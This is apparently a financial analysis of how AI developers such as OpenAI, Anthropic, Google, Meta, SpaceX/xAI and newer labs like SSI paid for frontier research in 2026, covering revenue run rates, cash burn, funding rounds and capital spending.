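OpenAI's autumn results are a more direct test. Its cash burn was $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and then climbed steeply, mainly because of compute contracts and hardware development, according to 杨. Yet its revenue run rate was the same at the end of November as at the end of September. Landymore reports that insiders attributed this to customers not increasing their spending. If so, demand had become the limit on revenue, and more chips would not have helped. The test is weak, though, because two months is a short time, a developer may pay for chips long before it can use them, and lower prices can hide a rise in use.

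OpenAI's own projections have also moved away from Friar's curve. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation that projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. That is growth of less than 80% a year, whereas revenue had been tripling each year.

### From $70 billion to $50 billion, then no growth

In late September 2026, several news organizations reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that it was about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributed the difference to accounting. For the higher figure, OpenAI had counted sales through cloud companies in full, as Anthropic does, because investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's.

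No customers had left, but Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) reported that the correction helped push the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, down 1.25% that day. Futures on technology shares recovered the next morning. Investors were evidently watching OpenAI's sales closely, though a one-day fall is little evidence of how much they would pay for its shares.

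OpenAI's sales were growing quickly at the time. Its revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The company told the Financial Times that its run rate had grown by more than 70% during the third quarter, which implies a run rate of at most about $29 billion at the end of June.

Growth then stopped, the Wall Street Journal reported on December 3. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that the $50 billion run rate at the end of November was about 20% below what the company had expected, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. Consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI had planned for, according to both that article and *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2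 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026).

Quarterly revenue can keep rising for a while after the run rate stops growing. At a run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI earns $12.5 billion in three months, 25% more than it earned from July to September, when sales were still climbing. The company forecasts nearly $13 billion for the fourth quarter, about as much as it earned in all of 2025. Its 2026 accounts will therefore show strong growth through the end of the year, and if the stall continues, it will only become visible in early 2027.

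The Journal's sources mainly blamed GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released in November. One early tester quoted by Forlini said he "genuinely hated" parts of it and would not choose it for coding over Anthropic's Opus 5.5, though he praised the way it operates a computer. Google's newest model was gaining users at the same time. This can't explain October, before GPT-6.2 came out, but it suggests that some customers were choosing between developers and had not lost interest in coding agents. OpenAI had benefited from a similar shift a few months earlier, when users moved to its Astra model during a weak period for Anthropic.

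### How much comes from businesses and from Codex

OpenAI began as the more consumer-oriented of the two companies. In early November, however, its president, Greg Brockman, said that business customers now supplied more than half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The company also said that its run rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

If business sales made up half of the $50 billion run rate at the end of September, they had doubled in three months, from about $12.5 billion to $25 billion. The total run rate grew by about $21 billion over the same period, so businesses accounted for roughly 60% of the growth. Their share of revenue would be 64%, or about $45 billion out of $70 billion, if OpenAI counted revenue as Anthropic does. That method would add $20 billion in sales through cloud companies, which sell mostly to businesses.

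Consumers supply most of the rest. OpenAI has around 100 million paying users, and in February it began to show advertisements in ChatGPT. Advertising reached a run rate of $1 billion in August (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*) and has since reached $3 billion (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). Advertising is only 6% of the total, but it does not depend on sales of coding agents.

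Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The figures reported from OpenAI's investor documents don't separate it from other business sales, so any estimate has to be indirect. In the Menlo Ventures survey, all developers other than Anthropic together had 60% of business spending on language models and 46% of the coding category. If c is again coding's share of the whole market, its share of these other developers' business revenue is

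0.46c / 0.60 = 0.77c.

That comes to 26% if coding is a third of the market and 38% if it is half. If OpenAI resembles the rest of this group and gets half of its revenue from businesses, coding accounts for 13% to 19% of the total. On a run rate of $50 billion, that would be $6 billion to $10 billion a year.

The true share could well be higher. The survey is a year old, and OpenAI has since cut prices and concentrated on agents for businesses. The estimate also leaves out programmers who use Codex through a personal ChatGPT subscription. Even if coding's share had doubled, it would still be below the half assumed for Anthropic. OpenAI could therefore keep most of its revenue without its coding customers, but Anthropic probably could not.

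### Losses and a higher forecast of cash burn

OpenAI told its investors that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. The adjusted figure excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which cost another $2.6 billion. With those included, the operating loss was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

OpenAI's adjusted loss grew more slowly than its revenue. The loss was $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Excluding stock compensation, costs rose by about $4.1 billion between the two quarters, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, enough to cover about 80% of the increase. Including stock compensation, revenue covered 43% of third-quarter costs, compared with 38% in 2025.

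OpenAI also raised its forecast of cash burn, which excludes shares given to staff but includes equipment. In February it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Since cash burn was modest in the first quarter, the new forecast implies almost $14 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. Besides compute, the money goes to a chip of OpenAI's own design and a consumer device.

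The increase in cash burn came from higher spending, not weak sales. OpenAI's latest revenue forecast for 2026, $35 billion, is about 16% higher than an earlier one, which implies the earlier figure was around $30 billion. The company therefore expected about $5 billion more from customers but still burned $20 billion more, so it spent roughly $25 billion more than planned. The two forecasts may not date from the same month, so this figure is approximate. But a company that could not get funding is unlikely to have overspent by anywhere near that much.

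The 2027 forecast depends much more on customers. It assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion, a figure the company gave investors before the stall became public.

### The $20 billion round

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and at first it expected to list that year. In August Friar told employees that Anthropic might list first, adding, "That's OK, we are running our own race." In September OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was prioritizing safety. The delay left private investors as OpenAI's main source of new equity.

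That same month, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion from investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays the Financial Times's account of the effort, which came from six people familiar with it. Demand fell short, and OpenAI reduced the request to as much as $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It raised about $11 billion at a first closing, when the first group of investors commits its money. By the start of December, OpenAI had given the other investors more time to decide.

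The expected investors included SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi-backed investment company MGX, and the American venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of his wealthy clients had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

The order of events makes it harder to blame OpenAI's fundraising trouble on the stall in revenue. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, shows that by November 2 OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion and had already accepted the lower valuation. Revenue had grown by almost 50% in the quarter that had just ended, and only one month of weak sales had followed. Investors may have had private information about October, but the stall can hardly explain why the company had trouble from the start. It more plausibly explains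 the difficulty in raising the remaining $9 billion.

The October correction could have mattered earlier. The first valuation of $1.4 trillion was exactly 20 times the $70 billion run rate then in circulation, close to the multiple investors had paid for Anthropic in May. Applying the same multiple to the corrected $50 billion would have cut the valuation to $1 trillion. It fell by only 11%, so at least the investors who bought seem to have understood that the correction did not change OpenAI's actual sales.

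### Why Anthropic found buyers and OpenAI did not

Anthropic raised $117.6 billion by selling shares that same autumn. The two companies sell similar products and share some investors, so comparing them looks like a natural experiment, in which the cases differ mainly in one respect. The obvious difference is that Anthropic earned more from coding agents.

However, the two companies grew at similar rates in the latest quarter investors could see. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put Anthropic's growth at around 47% and described OpenAI as the one regaining momentum. Their sales were also closer than they looked, at $70 billion and $80 billion when counted the same way. The largest difference by far was in losses. Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used, while OpenAI expected to burn $85 billion over two years. If customers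 made the difference, it was probably more because of the share of costs they covered than because of how fast their spending grew.

Price is one of several other differences that could account for the result. Anthropic accepted a lower valuation than people had expected in October, and at that level it had more buyers than it needed. OpenAI reduced its price by 11% and still had shares left. With both companies' sales counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about 18 times its run rate and Anthropic about 19, although OpenAI was losing far more money. "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," an investor in both told the Financial Times. The investor was objecting to the price, and a buyer who thinks $1.25 trillion is too much may be happy to pay $1 trillion.

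To raise $20 billion at the lower valuation of $1 trillion, OpenAI would have had to sell 2% of the company, only slightly more than the 1.6% it would have sold at $1.25 trillion. It may have refused the lower valuation because accepting it would set a bad precedent for its listing, or because it did not need the money urgently. Either way, the unsold shares are not proof that investors had no more money for the company.

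Investors in the private round also had a reason to wait that Anthropic's buyers lacked. OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027, and two investors told the newspaper that it might have to list below $1.25 trillion. Anyone who believed them could expect to pay less for the same shares within months and be able to sell them on the open market at any time.

AI shares in general were also falling. According to the news site 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5 alone. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days earlier would slow data center construction. On December 4, after the news of OpenAI's flat sales, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of the compute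 rental company CoreWeave fell 12%. Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a hostile Senate hearing that week.

Both companies had to sell in this market, so its fall alone can't explain why only one succeeded. But it probably hurt OpenAI more, because a company that will need more money next year depends on investors being willing to provide it then, while one that already covers its costs can wait for the market to recover. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. The elections came too late to explain the first price cut, which OpenAI had accepted by November 2, the day before the vote, though investors may have expected the result.

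Anthropic had also published its accounts, while OpenAI's investors had only selected figures. The most prominent of those, the company's run rate, had just dropped by $20 billion. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding current subscriptions to a projection of how much other customers will use its models, so outsiders can't check it against actual sales. Some investors may have stayed away because they couldn't tell how good the business was. Better accounts would have addressed that problem even if sales had stayed the same.

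Finally, a natural experiment requires the cases to be independent, and these two were not. Many funds limit how much they invest in one industry, and Anthropic was raising a record sum just as OpenAI was asking for money. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," said one investor in both companies. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, but investors had known for months that the IPO was coming and could have saved their money for it. To the extent that they did, Anthropic's sales to programmers determined which developer received the capital more than how much the field received, because the two companies together still took in almost $129 billion.

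How investors valued Anthropic after the sale is also uncertain. Dina cites a Financial Times valuation of $1.4 trillion at the start of December, slightly less than at the offering. Forlini reported two days later that the shares were trading 45% above the offering price, which would make the company worth more than $2 trillion. The two reports can't both be right. If Forlini's is, investors valued the two companies much further apart than their share sales suggested.

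The contrast is consistent with investors favoring the company whose customers pay its costs, but it can't show how strong that preference is. Price, secrecy and competition for the same money could each explain a $9 billion shortfall.

### What OpenAI could still pay for

OpenAI has given no sign that the difficult funding round slowed its research. It released GPT-6.2 while it was still looking for investors, and it is preparing a new family of models for markets such as cybersecurity. Its spending rose throughout the autumn.

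OpenAI could afford this because of the money it had raised earlier. The company said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, more than the $122 billion it raised in the spring. If it burned $14 billion in the last quarter and $40 billion in 2027, it would still have about $76 billion at the end of 2027 without selling more shares. The round's $9 billion shortfall would pay for less than three months of burn at the 2027 rate.

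Customer revenue affects that calculation far more than the round does. If OpenAI's run rate stayed at $50 billion through 2027, revenue would be $55 billion below the forecast, which is six times the amount missing from the round. The shortfall would use up another $27.5 billion if the company saved 50 cents in serving costs for each dollar of missing revenue, leaving about $49 billion. If it saved nothing, because it had already committed to pay for the compute, about $21 billion would remain.

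In either case OpenAI could cover its planned spending for 2027, but in the worse case it would enter 2028 with about three months of cash at its spending rate at that point. It would have to cut research or find new investors well before then, and those investors would see a company whose sales had not grown for more than a year.

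## Google, Meta and SpaceX: AI development paid for by other businesses

OpenAI relies on investors because it has no older business to support its research. Google and Meta have advertising, which earns them most of their money, and SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. If businesses like these can pay for frontier research, customers can't slow it down by refusing to buy coding agents.

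The table compares the three companies' results for the third quarter of 2026. Capital spending is what a company pays for buildings and equipment, here mostly data centers and chips. Free cash flow is the cash from operations that remains after capital spending.

| $ billions, July–September 2026 | Alphabet (Google) | Meta | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 127.6 | 64.6 | 14.6 |
| Cash from operations | 42.3 | about 32.8 | – |
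| Capital spending | 51.4 | 34.9 | 19.6 |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 40% | 54% | 134% |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | −2.1 | – |

Even Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, spent more than they brought in.

### Google: enough advertising profit for research, but not for every data center

Alphabet, Google's parent company, generated $127.1 billion of cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Its capital spending over the same period was $132 billion. To meet its plan for the year, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December.

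Advertising still pays for most of Google's AI development. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter. Google Cloud, which sells computing power and AI to businesses, made $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Services supplied 78% of the two divisions' combined profit. But Cloud's profit had tripled in a year, and that increase accounted for about 80% of the growth in Alphabet's operating income. Google's budget increasingly depends on business customers, many of whom come for AI.

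Google's advertising profit alone would easily cover research on the scale of its rivals'. Anthropic's research and development budget for the first half of 2026 was probably $9.7 billion, and OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research in 2025. Google Services made twice OpenAI's annual figure in profit in three months. Alphabet's capital spending exceeded that profit by $12.2 billion, but much of the new equipment will serve cloud customers, and Google would need less of it if those customers left.

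Google's spending has produced widely used AI. Xinhua reports that the Gemini app has reached a billion users. Google also sells Gemini Enterprise, which companies use to build and run agents for office work. FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, an automated summary of company results, reports that nearly 90% of the hundred largest American companies were using Gemini Enterprise by the summer. Neither figure separates coding from other work or shows how much customers pay.

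Google also has reason to keep developing AI to protect its search business. Revenue from Search grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and some investors fear that people will use AI instead of search engines, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Growth in clicks on Google's advertisements has also slowed (Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). But Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was helping searches grow at their fastest rate in five years. Google can't safely leave AI to its competitors in either case, but if the investors' fears are correct, the business that pays for its research will shrink.

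Alphabet already relies partly on outside money. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion worth to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and sold another $12.4 billion of shares. Together, these raised more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall, so Alphabet was also building a reserve for later spending.

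### Meta: large budgets and almost no AI sales

Meta comes closer to funding its AI entirely from another business. Advertising supplied $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in third-quarter revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The remaining $1.54 billion must also include headsets and smart glasses, so AI sold to businesses accounts for less than 2.4% of revenue.

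Meta nevertheless expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $2.12 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). AI was only part of the cause. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, also blames billions of dollars in legal settlements. Without those, free cash flow might have been slightly positive.

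Shareholders have objected to Meta's spending several times. The company cut back after they objected in 2022, but went on to spend more after they objected in 2025. In October 2022 its shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day, after it forecast higher costs while its revenue was falling. Much of the anger was about virtual reality. Within two weeks Meta announced 11,000 layoffs, and a few months later it cut its planned capital spending for 2023. In October 2025 the shares fell 11% in a day after Meta again announced higher spending, this time mainly for AI. It sold $30 billion of bonds that week and went ahead with the spending, and a year later its quarterly capital spending had nearly doubled.

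Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, held a majority of the votes on both occasions, so other shareholders could not have outvoted him. The clearest difference is that advertising revenue was shrinking in 2022 and growing by about a quarter in 2025. Two episodes are limited evidence, but they suggest that shareholders can restrain this kind of spending mainly when the business that pays for it is in trouble.

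It is less clear what the money has bought. Meta told investors in October that its Muse models had reduced the cost of processing content in offline evaluations, which are tests without live users. It also credited AI with improving its recommendations and advertising. These gains are valuable to a company that sells advertisements, but they are little evidence of how Muse would compare with Claude Code or Codex on a day-long programming task. Meta's revenue isn't conclusive either, because a company can build a good agent and keep it for its own engineers. Still, Meta has few paying customers to tell it where its agents fail.

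### SpaceX: investors paid first, then Anthropic

SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. Its AI division includes xAI's Grok models, the data centers that run them, and the social network X. The 2024 and 2025 results below come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus it filed before going public. The division's capital spending for 2025 comes from Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Registration filing summary*.

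| AI division, $ billions | Revenue | Operating loss | Capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 1.6 | – |
| 2025 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 7.6 | – | 16.4 |

xAI developed Grok with very little AI revenue. Nearly all of the division's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X, mainly from advertising, subscriptions and licensing data. Its research and development costs then more than quadrupled, from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025.

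SpaceX's other businesses could not have covered those costs. The division that includes Starlink, the satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI division lost, although The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* calls Starlink "the cash machine funding everything else". The combined company's operations brought in $6.8 billion of cash that year, while investors and lenders supplied $26.4 billion, so most of the money for Grok came from the capital markets.

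SpaceX raised more money in June 2026, when it sold shares to the public. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) describes a sale of 555,555,555 new shares at an expected price of $135, or $75 billion in total. In March SpaceX had borrowed $20 billion, mostly to pay off older debts of X and xAI, and it had agreed to repay that loan with the proceeds of a share sale. Repaying it in full would leave $55 billion that could be spent on new chips. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. Together with the $19.6 billion spent in the third quarter, that would use up roughly all of the remaining money in six months.

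The AI division's revenue almost tripled from the second quarter to the third, to $7.56 billion, and SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company, $2.79 billion (Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Starlink's division earned $2.37 billion of that profit, so rockets and AI together earned about $420 million. If the rocket division lost about as much as it had in the second quarter, roughly $600 million, the AI division made an operating profit of about $1 billion.

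That profit did not come from selling Grok to programmers. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centers, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which is half of the AI division's revenue. SpaceX is thus a poor example of AI development that does not need coding customers, because Anthropic gets much of its own revenue from them.

xAI's history also shows that a large research budget does not guarantee a successful product. Its $5.1 billion of research and development in 2025 was more than the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on research compute that year. Yet its AI sold poorly to businesses, and the company went through repeated layoffs and reorganizations, according to 卜, in *SpaceX完成对AI软件Cursor的并购，交易规模达600亿美元！*. xAI started two years later than Anthropic, which could explain part of the gap.

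### What shareholders will accept

These companies could spend much more on AI than their shareholders would like. Musk controls a majority of SpaceX's votes and can choose most of its directors. Alphabet and Meta also have special classes of shares that give their founders far more votes per share than other shareholders get. As long as such a company pays for AI out of its own cash, unhappy shareholders can do little except sell their shares.

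Investors have more influence over a company once it needs to raise money from them, as Alphabet did by the autumn of 2026. Gerut quotes the tech analyst Luke Lango, who wrote that Alphabet was "funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

Shareholders have reacted badly to several announcements of higher spending. In July Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion (S&P Global (2026)). FN2 calculates that its shares then fell 5.7%, after allowing for movements in the wider market. In August SpaceX reported quarterly capital spending of $18.4 billion, when analysts had expected about $13 billion. Its shares were already below the June offering price, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and they fell after the report. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed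 the fall to the spending, but early investors were also about to gain the right to sell some of their shares, which Fortune (2026) expected to push the price down further.

Alphabet's shares fell much more sharply on October 28, by over 11% in after-hours trading. Alphabet only confirmed its existing spending forecast for 2026 that day, so investors may have been reacting to something other than AI spending. Growth in Search fell well short of the 15% that analysts had expected, and an $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's investments reduced its reported profit. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, was satisfied with Cloud's results but wrote that "the problem is everything else". We can't tell how much each of these contributed to the fall.

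None of these reactions led to a cut in spending. Alphabet kept its plan for 2026, and its spending may reach $300 billion in 2027. Two months after its shares fell, SpaceX decided to double its quarterly capital spending.

As with Anthropic and OpenAI, a lower share price would barely restrict Alphabet's funding. The October fall erased more than $280 billion of its value, but to raise $84.8 billion, as it did in June, Alphabet would have had to sell 3.7% of the company after the fall, compared with 3.3% before it. The spending would stop only if shareholders refused to buy new shares at any reasonable price, and in June they bought on a very large scale.

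SpaceX is more exposed. Analysts expect its annual capital spending to reach $197 billion in the 2028 fiscal year, more than three times its current annualized revenue, so it needs investors to stay enthusiastic for years. SpaceX also says in its prospectus that it may reduce capital spending on AI and move the money to other divisions if its "near-term data center needs decrease in scale". Such caution is standard in a prospectus, but it contradicts the idea that SpaceX would keep spending on the same scale regardless of demand.

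### How much of the spending depends on other AI developers

Google and SpaceX build data centers partly to rent them to rival developers. If those rivals lost their coding customers, Google and SpaceX would lose rental income. Judging by its accounts, Meta earns very little, if anything, from such rentals.

Alphabet does not publish the share of its cloud revenue that comes from AI developers, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit for Anthropic's part. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. About $3.75 billion of that should have gone to SpaceX, leaving at most $6.2 billion for Google, Amazon and all other suppliers. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion, so Anthropic's compute purchases made up at most about a fifth of it, and probably much less. This limit could be too low if Google records sales of its AI chips before Anthropic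 records the cost. It also leaves out the other AI developers that rent from Google.

Future spending probably depends more heavily on these customers. FN2 puts Google Cloud's backlog, meaning contracted sales not yet delivered, at $514 billion in mid-2026. That is about four years of cloud revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic alone has promised its suppliers $895 billion, so it could easily account for a large part of Google's backlog.

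Comparing capital spending with advertising profit leads to the same conclusion. At the third-quarter rate, Google Services earns a profit of about $157 billion a year. That would cover nearly 80% of Alphabet's capital spending in 2026, but only about half of the $300 billion that may follow in 2027. The rest would have to come from cloud customers, lenders and shareholders, and the lenders and shareholders will want evidence that cloud customers are still paying. Alphabet also has $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031, so it could not cancel all of this spending quickly.

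The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power equals almost a quarter of what SpaceX's AI division spent on equipment in the third quarter. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, which makes SpaceX more dependent on other AI developers. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that SpaceX's expansion needs customers outside the technology industry, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX has not disclosed how much revenue it gets from such customers.

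Losing these tenants would be more likely to reduce Google's and SpaceX's construction of new data centers than to hurt their research. SpaceX told investors that it could take back the capacity it rents out and use it for its own projects.

### Competition for coding customers

Coding revenue could also matter by giving other companies a reason to compete for it. SpaceX is the best evidence of this. In April 2026, when Anthropic's run rate had just reached $30 billion, SpaceX acquired an option to buy Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and would have owed it $10 billion for backing out. SpaceX completed the purchase in August for $60 billion (Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). It paid in shares, so the deal used no cash that could have gone to research.

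According to 卜, Musk told employees that month that the company had to succeed in software. SpaceX and Cursor had already released Grok 4.5, a model for programming, finance and legal work. 卜 describes the acquisition as a way into one of the most commercially valuable markets in AI, where SpaceX would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. On this account, the revenue of those two companies helped persuade SpaceX to build coding agents.

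SpaceX's own explanation, given in its prospectus, emphasizes that programming produces good data for training models. A computer can check whether code works, and programmers quickly correct what doesn't, so each session leaves a record of attempts and results. The company expected these records to improve Grok. It also expected coding to create steady demand for its computing power, which is only partly an argument about revenue.

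If the data matters most, SpaceX would want programmers to use its agents even if they paid very little, and a fall in prices would hurt it less than a fall in use. If customers stopped using coding agents because they didn't trust them, the developer would lose training data as well as money. A wealthy parent company could replace the money, but hiring programmers to produce data probably wouldn't yield as much as a popular product does.

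The $60 billion price of Cursor suggests that SpaceX also had revenue in mind, since it could have bought a lot of programming data for much less. The company told investors that businesses might eventually spend $22.7 trillion on AI applications, by far the largest part of the market it hopes to serve. The claim is extravagant, but Anthropic's sales must have made it easier to believe.

The evidence for Google and Meta is only circumstantial. Alphabet's quarterly capital spending more than doubled in the year that Anthropic's coding sales began growing rapidly, but its cloud revenue also doubled that year, which is reason enough to build data centers. Meta increased its spending almost as fast without a comparable cloud business. Both companies were also training large models well before coding agents brought in much revenue.

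Rivals' coding revenue may therefore have influenced what these companies build more than how much they spend. An advertising company gets a clear return from AI that answers questions or chooses what to show people. It gains less from an agent that can work on software unsupervised for a day, unless it can sell the agent or use it internally. If the market for coding agents shrank, Google and Meta could still afford to train frontier models, but they would have one less reason to make those models autonomous.

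## New laboratories, sovereign funds and DeepSeek: money that arrives before sales

Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for AI research because they own other businesses. Some newer developers have no such business and few or no customers, yet investors have given them billions of dollars. Governments also buy shares in AI developers through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. The Chinese developer DeepSeek began inside a hedge fund. If these sources could pay for frontier development, developers would not need coding customers.

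### Laboratories that investors fund without sales

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest example of a laboratory that raised money before it had sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in March 2025 at a valuation of $30 billion, when it had around 20 employees. In July 2026 it still had no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

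Nvidia invested in SSI that month. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its investment, together with access to its new Vera Rubin systems, would let SSI increase its compute tenfold. Neither company disclosed the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put it at $5 billion. SSI had already raised $7 billion by PitchBook's count, which the Chinese technology site 智东西 cites in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), so Nvidia's $5 billion would bring the total to about $12 billion. The publicly known earlier rounds add up to only $3 billion, so if PitchBook is right, SSI raised another $4 billion without announcing it.

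Nvidia decided to invest after SSI gave it a rare look at its secret research, according to the companies' announcement. Promising research can therefore attract billions of dollars before a company has any sales. But Nvidia also wanted a customer for its chips, and SSI had been using Google's since 2025. The Israeli business newspaper Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). An investor with no chips to sell might have invested less after seeing the same research.

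Globes also reported in August that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, said that SSI would launch its first language model within days, though Sutskever said nothing. Investors who fund a company before it has sales may still expect sales within a few years.

Thinking Machines Lab has had a harder time raising money. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025. Four months later, investors put in nearly $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, not counting the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz led the round, which also included Nvidia and its rival AMD. The company had nothing to sell until October, when it launched Tinker, a service for customizing other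 developers' models.

Thinking Machines Lab soon sought up to $5 billion more at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. That attempt failed, three of its co-founders returned to OpenAI, and by September 2026 the company had lowered the valuation to about $40 billion. The news site Forkast suggested that the departures, a cooler market or both could explain the lower valuation.

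The size of the new round is uncertain. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first put it at $1 billion or more. It later raised the figure to $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The higher figure came from what Andreessen Horowitz had told its own investors. That firm already owns shares, so it has an interest in a large round at a high price. In early November the company was still preparing to raise $5 billion, and a third of its team had left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

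A laboratory without much revenue has little to show investors besides its researchers and their results. It doesn't depend on customers, who can leave within weeks, but its researchers can leave almost as quickly. If a founder resigns, a developer with coding revenue still has that revenue to show investors.

Other well-known researchers have raised smaller sums. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in March 2026 that his company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion. Late in 2026, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI and has hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

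### How long the money would last at the frontier

These are large sums for companies with few or no customers, but frontier research is also very expensive. The table shows how long each laboratory's capital would last if the laboratory matched Anthropic's spending on research compute and spent nothing on staff. Anthropic's research compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025 and roughly $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026.

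| Laboratory | Capital, $ billions | Months at Anthropic's 2025 rate | Months at its early 2026 rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMI Labs | 1.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Discovery Loop | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Thinking Machines, first round | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Thinking Machines, with another $6 billion | 8 | 23 | 7 |
| SSI, before Nvidia's investment | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| SSI, with another $5 billion | 12 | 35 | 11 |

The figures for Thinking Machines leave out an investment of unknown size that Nvidia made in March 2026.

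SSI's $12 billion would have paid for almost three years of research compute at Anthropic's 2025 spending rate, but less than one year at its early 2026 rate. Anyone who wants to match the leaders on money alone therefore has to raise about three times as much each year as in 2025.

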